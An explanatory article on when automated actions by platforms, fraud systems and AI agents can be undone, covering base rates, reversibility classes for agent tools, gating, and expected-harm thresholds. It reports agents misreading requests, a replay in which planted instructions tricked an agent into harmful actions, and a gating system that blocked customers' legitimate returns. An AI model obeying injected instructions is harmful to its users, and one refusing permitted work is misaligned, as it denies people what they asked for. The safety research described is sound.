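# Reversibility of automated online actions, and when they can be taken on uncertain evidence

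## What are automated online actions, and why does it matter whether they can be undone?

An automated online action is a step that software takes on an account, post, payment or file without a person first deciding that case. For example, a video site removes a clip, a bank's fraud system stops a transfer, or an AI model with access to somebody's mailbox sends a reply. Such software handles more cases than any staff could, and it works from incomplete information, so some of its actions are mistakes. How much harm a mistake does depends heavily on whether anyone can undo it. Suspicion alone may be enough to justify an action that can be undone quickly and completely, but it may be far too little to justify one that does permanent damage.

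Platforms and payment firms take many of these actions when they suspect a user of breaking the rules. The *Digital Services Act*, the European Union's main law on online platforms, lists the usual measures: showing a post to fewer people, cutting off the money it earns, blocking or removing it, and suspending or closing the account behind it. Platforms must submit a record of each such decision to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, which shows about 3.8 billion records for a recent six-month period. Of these, 43% are for fully automated decisions, or roughly nine million a day. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says in *How technology detects violations* that it removes millions of posts and accounts every day, most of them automatically.

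AI agents are the newer setting for automated online actions. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task for a user by calling tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a payment service. The doubt here is about what the user meant, rather than whether the user did something wrong.

### From a signal to a reversal

Take an invented seller, Lena, who deals in second-hand cameras on an online marketplace. On holiday she logs in from a new country, changes the bank account for her payouts and lists a dozen lenses within an hour. These are signals, facts about her behaviour that a thief with a stolen password would also produce. A classifier, a model that scores how likely a case is to belong to a category, combines them into a score of 0.93 for "hijacked account". The marketplace has set its threshold at 0.90. The score is above it, so the software suspends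 the account, hides the listings and places a hold on the 1,400 euros that buyers have already paid. (A hold is a temporary stop that ends in release or in a final decision.)

Separate systems usually handle scoring and acting. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and another system that determines whether to delete the post, show it lower in people's feeds, or send it to a human reviewer. The same score can therefore lead to a mild step or a drastic one, and the company chooses which. Lena's marketplace, for example, could have held the money and left everything else alone.

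Lena then receives a notice. In the EU, a platform must give the user a "statement of reasons" explaining what it decided and why. Lena appeals and sends in her hotel bill and some old invoices. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman) requires a platform to reverse an unwarranted decision "without undue delay" and forbids it to decide appeals by automated means alone. Meta is testing a shift towards AI-first enforcement, but according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people still make the final decision when a user appeals a disabled account. On the sixth day, a reviewer reinstates Lena.

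Reversals like hers are common. Platforms reversed about 50 million decisions over two years, or 30% of the 165 million appeals they received, according to a European Commission summary relayed in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026). That rate covers only people who appealed, who probably had better cases than the rest, so it can't be used as an estimate of the overall error rate.

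### From a request to an effect

Omar, who is also invented, runs training courses. He tells an agent with access to his mail and calendar to "cancel Thursday's session". Two entries on Thursday could fit, a physiotherapy appointment and a workshop with forty paying clients. Omar means the physiotherapy appointment. The agent has only his sentence and the calendar, and it picks the workshop because that entry has the word "session" in its title.

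It then writes out a tool call: the tool's name (delete an event), the entry's number, and an option to notify everyone invited. Nothing has happened yet. In many systems the proposed call first reaches a gate, a check that lets the call through, refuses it or refers it to the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes such a gate in the coding agent made by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. That gate is a classifier aimed at actions that are irreversible, destructive or outside the user's own environment. Omar's simpler gate checks only whether he has allowed the agent to delete calendar entries, and he has. The calendar server runs the call, which deletes the entry and sends forty emails. The building's booking system releases the room, and another tenant takes it before lunch. The server returns a success message to the agent, and the agent tells Omar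 that Thursday's session has been cancelled.

Every step was permitted. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) starts from the point that permission to call a tool does not determine whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it. The paper sorts agent tools into five classes by how much recovery is possible.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes misreadings of this kind, adapted from the company's incident log. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a body of code), and it issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's.

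### Two kinds of error, and why good detectors are often wrong

Lena's suspension was a false positive, an action taken against an innocent case. If a real thief had been in her account and scored 0.85, the result would have been a false negative, a harmful case that the system let through. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 would catch that thief but also suspend more honest people who are on holiday. The terms work the same way for an agent's gate. Anthropic counts a harmless action that the classifier blocks as a false positive and a dangerous one that it lets through as a false negative, which is what happened with Omar's workshop.

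Even a detector with low error rates often produces flags that are mostly wrong. Suppose a marketplace has 1,000,000 accounts, and 0.1% of them belong to violators. Its detector catches 90% of the violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would then flag 900 violators and 9,990 other accounts, so about 92% of its flags would be wrong.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
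| Violators | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Innocent users | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All accounts | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,890 flags, 900 are right, which is about 8%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer without the head count:

(0.001 × 0.90) / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083

The innocent group is so large that the 1% flagged by mistake outnumber the correctly flagged violators eleven to one. A flag raises the probability of a violation from one in a thousand to about one in twelve, but it is still weak evidence, meaning that it leaves a substantial chance that the suspicion is wrong.

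Catching more violators barely changes this. If a detector caught every violator but kept the same 1% rate of false alarms, 9% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the original detector's false alarms to 0.1% would raise the figure to 47%. If the original detector were used on a group in which one account in ten is a violator, about 91% of its flags would be correct, provided its error rates stayed the same. So checking only accounts that buyers have already complained about may help more than buying a better model.

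Security researchers have known about this problem for decades. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) analyzed it for software that watches a computer network for break-ins. He assumed a million log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He also expected that a security officer who kept getting false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms.

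Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a detector when violations are rare. The detector in the table classifies 98.99% of accounts correctly, but one that never flagged anybody would score 99.9%. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a study of automated content analysis, makes the same point about terrorist propaganda, which is so rare that a model can score above 99.9% without ever finding any. EU rules require platforms to report precision and recall, as well as accuracy, for the content they remove automatically (*Accounting for Trust and Safety*, 2026). Precision is the share of flags that are correct (8% in the table), and recall is the share of violators that the detector catches (90%).

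Newer AI models still have this problem, though some handle it much better than others. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested several models on a random sample of posts, 2.4% of which human annotators had flagged. Gemma 3 flagged 55.1% of the posts in one setting. Even if it caught every post the annotators had flagged, fewer than one in twenty of its flags matched a human one. Gemini 3.5 flagged less than 6% in every setting.

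### What comes back and what does not

Because these flags are so unreliable, a platform that acts on them will have to undo many of its actions, and undoing can mean different things. Suppose a city tows a legally parked car, then returns it undamaged to the same space. This is restoration for the car, because its state is exactly what it was before. The owner had to pay for a taxi, and the city refunds the fare. The refund is compensation, a further action that reaches an acceptable state without restoring the old one. The owner also missed her sister's wedding, which is residual harm, a loss the affected person does not get back when the action is reversed.

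Compensation has a long history in database engineering. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long database job into smaller steps and, if the job failed partway, running "compensating transactions" to amend the steps already finished. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) illustrates the method with a customer who returns a purchase. The shop can give a refund or store credit, but the sale may also have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list, and someone has to decide what to do about those. The shop's accounts balance again afterwards, but the shop may not be in the same position as it would have been without the sale.

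Reversing what happened to Lena means restoring four things. The simplest is the stored state, which is her listings, photos and ratings. The marketplace can put these back if it kept a copy, but Waghmare and Sufi note that replacing a file with its saved version can erase work a colleague has done since it was saved.

She also needs access. Her data may have sat untouched on the server all week while she couldn't log in, sell or reach her 1,400 euros. She also lost six days, including a weekend on which she would normally sell most of her stock. The marketplace could pay her something for that time, but it couldn't restore it. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can revise their work midway, treats the time a task has used up as a sunk cost that no rollback recovers.

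The fourth thing is secrecy. When the marketplace suspended Lena, it told her buyers that it suspected fraud. The marketplace can send a correction, which some of them will believe, but it cannot make them forget the first message. Similarly, if an agent publishes a post by mistake and then deletes it, the people who read it still know what it said.

The effects in Omar's Thursday example can be divided in a similar way. The calendar entry is restored unchanged from the trash folder. A second email tells the forty clients that the workshop is on after all. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes this kind of compensation for mistaken notifications. By then, however, several clients have made other plans, and someone else has the room. An undo button that restored only the calendar entry would look as if it had worked. *Task-State Governance*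 warns against this "illusion of complete reversibility", and its rollback screen marks the effects that the software cannot compensate for by itself.

### Doing nothing also has consequences

Software shouldn't always hold back when it is in doubt, because waiting can also cause harm. If a thief really had been in Lena's account, each hour of delay would have let him collect more money from buyers and move it out of reach. Reinstating Lena after six days is much easier than finding money that has passed through three foreign accounts. Or suppose a user asks an agent to file a grant application that is due at midnight, then goes to bed. If the agent stops at 11:50 to ask which of two budgets to attach, the application will miss the deadline, and answering the question later won't undo that.

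*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma for break-in alarms. When attackers are rare, acting on every alarm is wasteful because so many are false, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. The action threshold lies between these extremes. It is the probability of a violation above which acting is expected to do less harm than not acting. The threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so it differs from one action to the next, even for the same account and the same evidence. A one-in-twelve chance that a thief is using the account may well justify asking for a second login code but would hardly justify deleting the account.

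## How can one tell in advance whether an action can be undone?

Software that sets its threshold by the harm of a mistake has to know, before it acts, whether anyone could undo the mistake. Researchers in AI planning, who study how to find a sequence of actions leading from a starting point to a goal, call an action reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the state before it, as Kang, Cho and colleagues recount in *POLAR* (2026). Later work distinguished stronger and weaker kinds of reversibility, and other researchers trained agents to learn from experience whether they could return to an earlier state. Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability, which Waghmare and Sufi cite as a precedent, penalizes an agent for actions, such as smashing a vase, that prevent it from reaching states it could otherwise still have reached.

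The planners' definition works well for a sliding puzzle, where the board is the whole state and moving a tile back restores it. It is harder to apply to an office, whose state includes files that other people are editing, money on its way to a supplier, and what clients believe about the schedule.

### Three requirements and five classes

Waghmare and Sufi give three requirements for restoring the exact prior state after an agent uses a tool. A version history or a copy made before the action must contain that state in full. The agent must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

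All three requirements have to be met. If an agent removes an employee's access to a folder by mistake, an audit log may show exactly which rights she had, but the agent can't restore them if only an administrator can grant them. In Omar's case, the calendar's trash folder met the first requirement and his own account met the second, but the third wasn't met because of the emails to his clients.

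Waghmare and Sufi use these requirements to define a scale of five classes, each with a suggested policy for how freely an agent may act. The examples below are tools they tested on Git, a program that stores successive versions of code, and SQLite, a small database program.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone | Show the code changes that are ready to go into the next version |
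| R1, restorable | All three requirements hold | Act, then tell the user | Save a new version of the code |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches a state the user accepts, at a limited cost that is knowable in advance | Ask, or draw on a budget approved beforehand | Create a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes another person, an outside process or unlimited effort. Changes to access, passwords, availability or physical things also belong here | Ask every time | Clear the list of changes prepared for the next version |
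| R4, irreversible | The call discloses something, destroys it for good, or has another effect that nothing can recall or compensate | Never act alone | Run a command that overwrites database rows |

The worst effect of a call decides its class, and a tool that the classifier doesn't recognize counts as R4. A person can still approve an R4 action. The details of a call can lower its class, but a rule that allows this should describe a narrow form known to be safe. For example, a database command doesn't qualify just because it starts with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, since it may call a function that changes something. Saving a copy first can lower the class to R1, but the original class applies again if the copy fails. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a disclosure.

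The scale doesn't measure how much harm an action does. Sending a customer an email with a spelling mistake is R4, though hardly anyone would care. Cancelling a flight for a 300-euro fee may be R2. A sensible threshold needs to account for both how much harm a mistake does and how much of that harm someone can undo.

### Deleting a message

An action's class can depend on facts that the agent doesn't control. Suppose Omar's agent is tidying a group chat with his clients and deletes a message that gives the room for Thursday's workshop. If the app lets Omar restore deleted messages for thirty days, and he restores this one before anyone has opened the chat, all three requirements hold and the deletion is R1. If only the app's administrator can restore it, the deletion is R3. If nobody has a copy, it is R4.

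Suppose that some clients had already read the message, open the chat again while it is missing, and conclude that the room has changed. Restoring the message doesn't undo that conclusion, so the third requirement fails. A second message confirming the room would probably be enough, which makes the deletion R2 as long as Omar accepts that outcome. If one of the clients has already driven to the wrong building, R2 seems to overstate how reversible the deletion is.

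Agents may also try to undo a message by deleting it. If an agent posts a client's private phone number in the chat and deletes it before anyone sees it, the deletion works. Once another client has read the number, the post is R4, and deleting it only stops more people from seeing it. Waghmare and Sufi classify intended delivery to outsiders as R4 even if the sender can delete the stored message. *Revisable by Design* counts a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Each view fits some emails, since a correction can repair a wrong meeting time but not a leaked phone number.

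The agent has to choose a reversibility class before it acts, when it can't know who will open the chat in the next ten minutes. It can check whether anyone has read the message so far, and otherwise it should assume the worst case it can't rule out.

Waghmare and Sufi's own rules are looser about changes that merely trigger a notification. They class such a change by how recoverable it is and ignore the notification. Omar's calendar deletion might then count as R1 despite the forty emails. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that clearer guidance is needed on how to distinguish intended disclosure from incidental notification.

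### What tools declare about themselves

Somebody has to assign these classes, and an obvious place to look is the tool itself. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A server, the program that offers the tools, can attach hints to each of them. In a post from March, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes four:

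- **Read-only:** the tool changes nothing. The default is false.
- **Destructive:** the tool may delete or overwrite things, rather than only add to them. The default is true.
- **Idempotent:** repeating the same call has no further effect. The default is false.
- **Open-world:** the tool deals with outside entities, such as websites or other people. The default is true.

Under the defaults, agent software should treat a tool without hints as one that may destroy things and reach the outside world. Many servers come without hints, and agent software varies in how strictly it follows the defaults. A server can also give false hints, such as marking a tool as read-only when it deletes the user's files. Model Context Protocol's developer documentation, *Class ToolAnnotations*, therefore warns against basing any decision about tool use on hints from an untrusted server.

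Even accurate hints describe what a call does, but not whether another call can reverse it, who may make that call, what it costs or how long it remains possible. For example, a hotel booking with free cancellation until Friday can carry the same hints as a wire transfer to a stranger, because both change something and interact with the outside world.

The gap appears when Waghmare and Sufi translate hints into their classes. They put read-only tools in R0 and all other open-world tools in R4. The remaining tools go in R1 if they only add things and R3 if they may destroy things. No combination of hints gives R2, so the hotel booking is classed as R4, the same as the wire transfer.

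Waghmare and Sufi compared this translation with their own draft labels for 536 tools on 20 servers. They found comparable hints for 481 of the tools, and the hints and labels differed on 118 of these, about a quarter. The hints gave the higher class for 85 tools and the lower class for 33. For 41 tools, an agent following the hints would have asked the user for approval that the draft labels didn't require. More worryingly, for 20 tools it would have acted without asking when the draft labels required approval. The hints marked ten of these 20 as read-only, while the draft labels marked them as irreversible.

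A disagreement doesn't show which side is wrong. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the labels with the help of AI, and they are still drafts. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed, and left two unrated for lack of evidence. Of the other 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft label, 67 were higher and 6 were lower.

The matches were mostly at the two ends of the scale. The review's labels matched 28 of the 34 R0 labels and 30 of the 34 R4 labels, but only one of the 31 R1 labels. The other 30 moved up, half to R2 and half to R3 or R4. This matters because R1 is the only class in which the suggested policy lets an agent change something without asking or having a budget. Some of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could carry out the recovery.

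The 51% match rate suggests that even people who know the scale well can't yet apply it consistently. It doesn't estimate accuracy, because the only reviewer was a coauthor who had seen the AI's suggestions.

### When an undo erases somebody else's work

Trying to undo an action is a better test of whether it can be undone than getting a second opinion on its label. In one set of tests, Waghmare and Sufi applied an agent's edit to a file, sometimes followed by a colleague's edit, and then used three methods to remove the agent's change. The third method, a merge, compares the saved copy with the agent's version and the current file. Each result was the same for all four variants of the file.

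| Recovery method | No later edit | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put back the saved copy | Restores the file | Erases the colleague's work | Erases the colleague's work |
| Put it back only if nobody has edited the file since | Restores the file | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |
| Merge | Restores the file | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's | Stops and leaves the file alone |

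By the planners' definition, restoring the saved copy worked every time, because it returned the file to exactly the state it was in before the agent changed it. But it also deleted the paragraph the colleague had added since. A good undo therefore has to remove the mistake while keeping other people's later work.

The same thing happened in some of the 16 scenarios that Waghmare and Sufi ran on Git and SQLite. In one, the agent saved a new version of some code, and a contributor saved another on top of it. The command to undo the latest version removed the contributor's version from the history and left the agent's, although the contributor's file was still on the disk. In another, the agent created a database table and somebody else added a row. Deleting the table also deleted the row, and the database again looked exactly as it had at the start. In both cases, a guard that blocked undoing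 an action if anything had changed since prevented the loss.

Other undo commands left small differences from the original state. Undoing a saved version in the middle of a Git merge restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way. Waghmare and Sufi take this as evidence against labelling the tool R1 in every situation. Deleting a table with automatically numbered rows left an empty internal table in the database, which is a reason to label table creation R2.

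Preparation could also make an R4 action recoverable. After the agent overwrote a database row, the database's rollback command did nothing, because the change was already final. But with a copy of the old values, Waghmare and Sufi could restore the row, even if somebody had since edited a different row. If somebody had edited the same row, the reversal kept the newer value.

The browser tests show that an action's name is a poor guide to whether it can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web pages, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's restore function. Chromium and Firefox brought back unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't. All three lost unsaved text from an editor with formatting, but they brought back everything if the page had stored each change on the computer as the user typed. Closing a tab may therefore be harmless on one page and destroy an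 hour's writing on another. The draft label for closing a tab is R3, and Sufi's review put closing the browser in R4.

Waghmare and Sufi ran Safari differently from the other two browsers, so the differences in results may not come from the browsers themselves. They chose all these cases to test particular labels and used artificial files on their own machines, so the results can't show how often an undo fails in ordinary use. They also didn't test what happens when two people write at the same moment.

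### Would the classes stop the right actions?

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, to see when an agent would have had to ask for approval. The runs came from two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. In 949 runs, the agent read planted instructions meant to trick it into a harmful action. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible in 29 of these.

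Their software would have asked for approval before all 29. Its session guard treats any call that could send data out as R4 once the agent has read data, unless every destination is on an approved list. A cruder rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have caught 18 of them. The guard does better because it tracks the whole session. The Model Context Protocol project points out that the risk of a tool for searching emails depends on what else the agent can do.

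All 11 extra catches depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, because the address an agent requests can contain private data. When Waghmare and Sufi instead counted these visits as ordinary reading, the number of catches fell back to 18.

Sorting actions by reversibility did not reduce the number of questions for users in this replay. On the 1,209 harmless runs, users would have faced 1,904 questions under the session guard and 1,895 under the cruder rule, or about 1.6 per run in both cases. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a question under the guard. Questions this frequent could weaken the protection if users start approving requests without reading them. Allowing saved copies to lower an action's class removed just one question from the harmless runs.

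A replay can't show what the agent or the user would have done after being asked. Waghmare and Sufi did not measure harm in real use or claim that their system reduces it.

### Rating a whole task

Waghmare and Sufi class one call at a time. *Revisable by Design* also tries to rate a whole task by the tools available for it. It begins with four classes. An idempotent action leaves the world unchanged, like reading a file. (MCP uses the word more broadly, for any tool whose repeated use has no further effect.) A reversible action *a* has an inverse *a*⁻¹, so that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ is equivalent to doing nothing:

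exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

The compensable and irreversible classes correspond roughly to R2 and R4, though an action also counts as irreversible if its only remedy costs too much. Whether an action has an inverse can depend on timing. *Revisable by Design* gives deleting a file as the inverse of creating it, but this works only until a colleague writes something in the file.

The reversibility ratio of a task, ρ, is the share of its tools that are idempotent or reversible. If an agent has twelve tools and nine of them only read files or edit drafts, ρ is 9/12 = 0.75. *Revisable by Design* concludes that a run of *n* actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions that are costly or impossible to undo. For this agent, a run of 20 actions would contain at least five on average. This follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often, but an agent may well search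 the web a hundred times and send one email, or have a single payment tool among twenty and use it first.

The experiments give the ratio limited support. The researchers had a DeepSeek-V3 agent use simulated tools to plan events, arrange trips and publish reports, then changed the instructions partway through. Their method went back to the first action that conflicted with the new instructions, repaired what it could and continued from there. An AI judge then scored the result from 1 to 5. For comparison, they told another agent about the change at the start.

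| Reversibility ratio | Agent that revised its work | Agent that knew from the start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.70 | 3.89 | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 3.06 | 3.83 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 2.84 | 3.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 2.92 | 3.36 | 0.44 |

The gap jumps when the first hard-to-undo tools appear and then shrinks as the ratio falls, whereas it should keep growing if a lower ratio made revising harder. Scores also fall for the agent that knew from the start, so part of the decline has nothing to do with undoing. In these tests, the presence of hard-to-undo tools mattered, but the exact ratio was a poor guide to how much trouble they would cause.

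### Searching for a way back before acting

POLAR, a system that Kang and colleagues built, applies the planners' definition almost literally. Before a call runs, POLAR searches for a sequence of further calls that would reverse it, and blocks the call if it finds none that is good enough. It relies on a list of what each tool does and what would reverse it, which a person writes for each type of business, rather than trying the sequence out.

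POLAR gives each step needed to undo an action a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores *w*, the list author's confidence in that entry. An action that can be reversed only under some condition scores *w* if the condition holds at the time and 0 if it doesn't. A compensating step scores *w* × (1 − loss), where loss represents a cost such as a cancellation fee. Anything that permanently uses up a resource or sends something outside the system scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR requires at least 0.80.

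Suppose a passenger can reverse a flight change by paying a fee to change back. With a *w* of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, the score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so POLAR allows the change. If a higher fee raised the loss to 0.20, the score would be 0.76 and POLAR would block it.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using six AI models. Reward, a score for completing the task correctly, rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models and fell for the two strongest. On shop tasks it fell for five of the six models, by as much as 0.24.

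Some of the gains are less certain than they look, because the averages leave out runs that ended in an error, and those runs differed with and without POLAR. When Kang and colleagues compared only the runs that finished without an error both with and without POLAR, one of the four airline gains fell from 0.11 to 0.07, a gain that could be due to chance.

The gains may also have little to do with identifying which actions can be undone. In a separate test on one model, Kang and colleagues made POLAR ignore everything on its list except exact inverses. The airline's list has none, so the system blocked almost every change. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version, possibly because an agent that often makes mistakes does better when it is allowed to do less.

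In the shop, POLAR mostly blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, because they have effects outside the system. But a customer who asks to send back shoes wants those effects. Kang and colleagues think such refusals plausibly explain the losses, though they didn't establish which of the blocked calls were harmful. The version they tested doesn't check whether the customer asked for the return. Another version checks for the customer's consent before it blocks anything, but they withheld its comparative results because their archived figures conflicted.

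## How strong must the evidence be before a system acts?

POLAR requires every method of undoing an action to score 0.80, however likely the action is to be right. A platform deciding whether to suspend an account needs a rule that weighs the likelihood that suspension is right against the harm a mistake would do. The standard rule compares the expected harm of each option, weighting the harm of each possible outcome by its probability.

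### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a thief controls an account. Let *H* be the harm that suspending it would prevent if there is a thief, and *W* the harm that suspending it would do to an innocent owner. Leaving the account alone has an expected cost of *pH*, because it does harm only if there is a thief. Suspending it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, because it does harm only if there isn't. Suspension is therefore the cheaper choice when

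*pH* > (1 − *p*)*W*

Solving for *p* gives the action threshold:

threshold = *W* / (*W* + *H*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful suspension does nine times as much harm as a missed thief, the threshold is 90%. The ratio of harms can also be worked out from the threshold. Lena's marketplace suspended accounts that scored above 0.90. If those scores were true probabilities, the marketplace was, intentionally or not, treating the suspension of an honest seller as nine times as bad as leaving a thief in an account.

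How bad a wrongful suspension is depends largely on what happens afterwards:

*W* = *cT* + (1 − *q*)*R*

Here *c* is the harm that each day of suspension does to an innocent owner, *T* is the number of days until the marketplace reverses its mistake, *q* is the chance that it ever reverses it, and *R* is the harm to the owner if it never does. We measure harm in days of wrongful suspension, so *c* = 1. Suppose that a hijacking does 100 units of harm and that permanently losing an account does its owner 500.

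| Days to reversal (*T*) | Chance of reversal (*q*) | Harm to an innocent owner (*W*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 2 + 25 = 27 | 21% |
| 30 | 95% | 30 + 25 = 55 | 35% |
| 2 | 50% | 2 + 250 = 252 | 72% |
| 30 | 50% | 30 + 250 = 280 | 74% |

Every row uses the same classifier, and only the appeal process differs. If an account has a 50% chance of being hijacked, a marketplace with the best of these appeal processes should suspend it, but one with the worst should not. In this example, slow appeals matter much less than unsuccessful ones. Cutting the wait from 30 days to 2 barely changes the threshold if half of the innocent owners never get their accounts back.

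*q* is easy to overestimate. An appeals department can count how many appeals succeed, but *q* also depends on how many innocent people appeal. If 40% of them appeal and 90% of those appeals succeed, *q* is 0.36, and the threshold is 76% even with a two-day turnaround.

### Buying time with a hold

So far the marketplace has had to choose between suspending the account and doing nothing. It could also place a two-day hold on the account while somebody investigates. Suppose that the investigation costs 5 units and always reaches the right answer, and that the hold stops a thief as completely as a ban would. At *p* = 0.3, the options compare as follows:

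| Choice | Cost if there is a thief | Cost if the owner is innocent | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the flag | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Ban the account permanently | 0 | 500 | 350 |
| Hold for two days and review | 5 | 7 | 6.4 |

The 6.4 is 5 for the review plus 1.4 for the 70% chance of keeping an innocent owner out for two days. If the marketplace instead suspended the account and waited for an appeal, the total would be 0.7 × 27 = 18.9 under the best process in the earlier table. The hold's total is lower because a reviewer looks at every case, so an innocent owner doesn't have to win an appeal to get back in.

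With these numbers, a hold is better than ignoring the flag once *p* passes about 7%, and better than a permanent ban until *p* reaches about 99%. A hold would be justified even in the base-rate example, where only 8% of the flags were correct.

Real reviewers make mistakes, though. Let *a* be the chance that the reviewer permanently bans an innocent owner, and *b* the chance that the reviewer releases a thief. At *p* = 0.3, the expected cost of the hold becomes

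6.4 + 350*a* + 30*b*

If both error rates are 5%, the total is 25.4, which is still better than ignoring the flag. If both are 10%, it is 44.4, and the marketplace would do better to leave the account alone. The break-even point is about 6%.

Banning an innocent owner is the worse mistake here, so it helps if reviewers lean towards release. A reviewer who bans 2% of innocent owners and releases 20% of thieves brings the total loss to 19.4. It helps more to let owners appeal the reviewer's ban through the two-day process that reverses 95% of mistakes, which would reduce the loss from a wrongful ban from 500 to 27. The total for a hold with 10% error rates would then be only 11.3, provided the people hearing the appeal didn't repeat the reviewer's mistakes.

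### Why waiting has a value

Environmental economists have long studied the benefit of waiting before doing something irreversible. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate article, studied decisions such as whether to develop wild land. A government that preserves a valley can still build a dam there later, but it can't get the valley back after building one.

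Suppose a dam is worth 10, and the valley has a 30% chance of being worth 30, perhaps because of a rare plant, and is otherwise worth nothing. The valley's expected value is 9, so building the dam is slightly better than preserving the valley if the government must decide now. If a survey could settle the question within a year, and the delay would cost 1, the government could wait, then keep the valley if it was worth 30 and build the dam if it wasn't. The expected value of waiting is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 15, so waiting is the best choice even if the government doesn't mind risk.

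The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis describes this benefit as "quasi-option value", the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The guidance lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more as the conditions for including it. In the marketplace example, the hold saves 23.6 units compared with ignoring the flag, the better of the two immediate choices.

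The opportunity to learn is the condition platforms can most easily fail to meet. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever the government decided about the land. A platform often learns nothing just by waiting. If nobody reviews a held account and the hold turns into a ban after two days, the marketplace has the drawbacks of both a permanent ban and a two-day delay. If the hold expires without a review, a thief who was using the account can resume.

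The choice of action can also affect what evidence the marketplace gets. Freezing an account stops the theft, but it also stops the behaviour that might have shown who was in control. Asking for a second login code can produce evidence, since the real owner can usually supply the code and a thief often can't. This step may be worth taking even if it prevents little harm directly.

Arrow and Fisher's conclusion holds most reliably for all-or-nothing decisions, such as building a dam or closing an account. It holds less generally for decisions about how much to do, such as how far to reduce a post's audience.

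### The same rule in court

Judges face a similar problem when they consider a preliminary injunction, an order that tells someone to do or stop doing something until the court decides the case. The judge has to act before hearing all the evidence, and either choice may do damage that the final judgment can't repair. In 1978 the legal scholar John Leubsdorf proposed that courts should minimize the probable irreparable loss of rights from hasty decisions. *Injunctions by the Numbers* (Silberman, 1987) recounts that Leubsdorf would multiply each side's irreparable loss by the probability that the side is in the right, then choose the order with the smaller expected loss. He thought it impractical to put exact numbers on these quantities but considered the model useful for judging the tests that courts already applied.

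Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, turned the idea into a formula. Hospital Products made surgical staplers, and American Hospital Supply distributed them. The manufacturer declared their contract over and told the dealers so by telegram. The distributor sued, and a trial judge ordered the manufacturer to honour the contract until the trial. The manufacturer filed for bankruptcy two months later. Posner, writing for the majority of a federal appeals court, upheld the order. He wrote that a judge should grant an injunction only if

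*P* × *H*ₚ > (1 − *P*) × *H*_d

*P* is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, *H*ₚ is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and *H*_d is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. Judges can include harm to third parties on either side of the inequality. This is the same inequality as the marketplace's, with *H*ₚ in place of *H* and *H*_d in place of *W*.

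The case also shows how the calculation depends on whether a mistake can be repaired. The distributor's loss was irreparable mainly because the manufacturer was insolvent and might never pay damages. The manufacturer was better protected, because the distributor had posted a $5 million bond that could compensate the manufacturer if the order proved wrong. Judge Swygert, who dissented, doubted that money could make up for losing one of the only two companies in the non-communist world that made such staplers.

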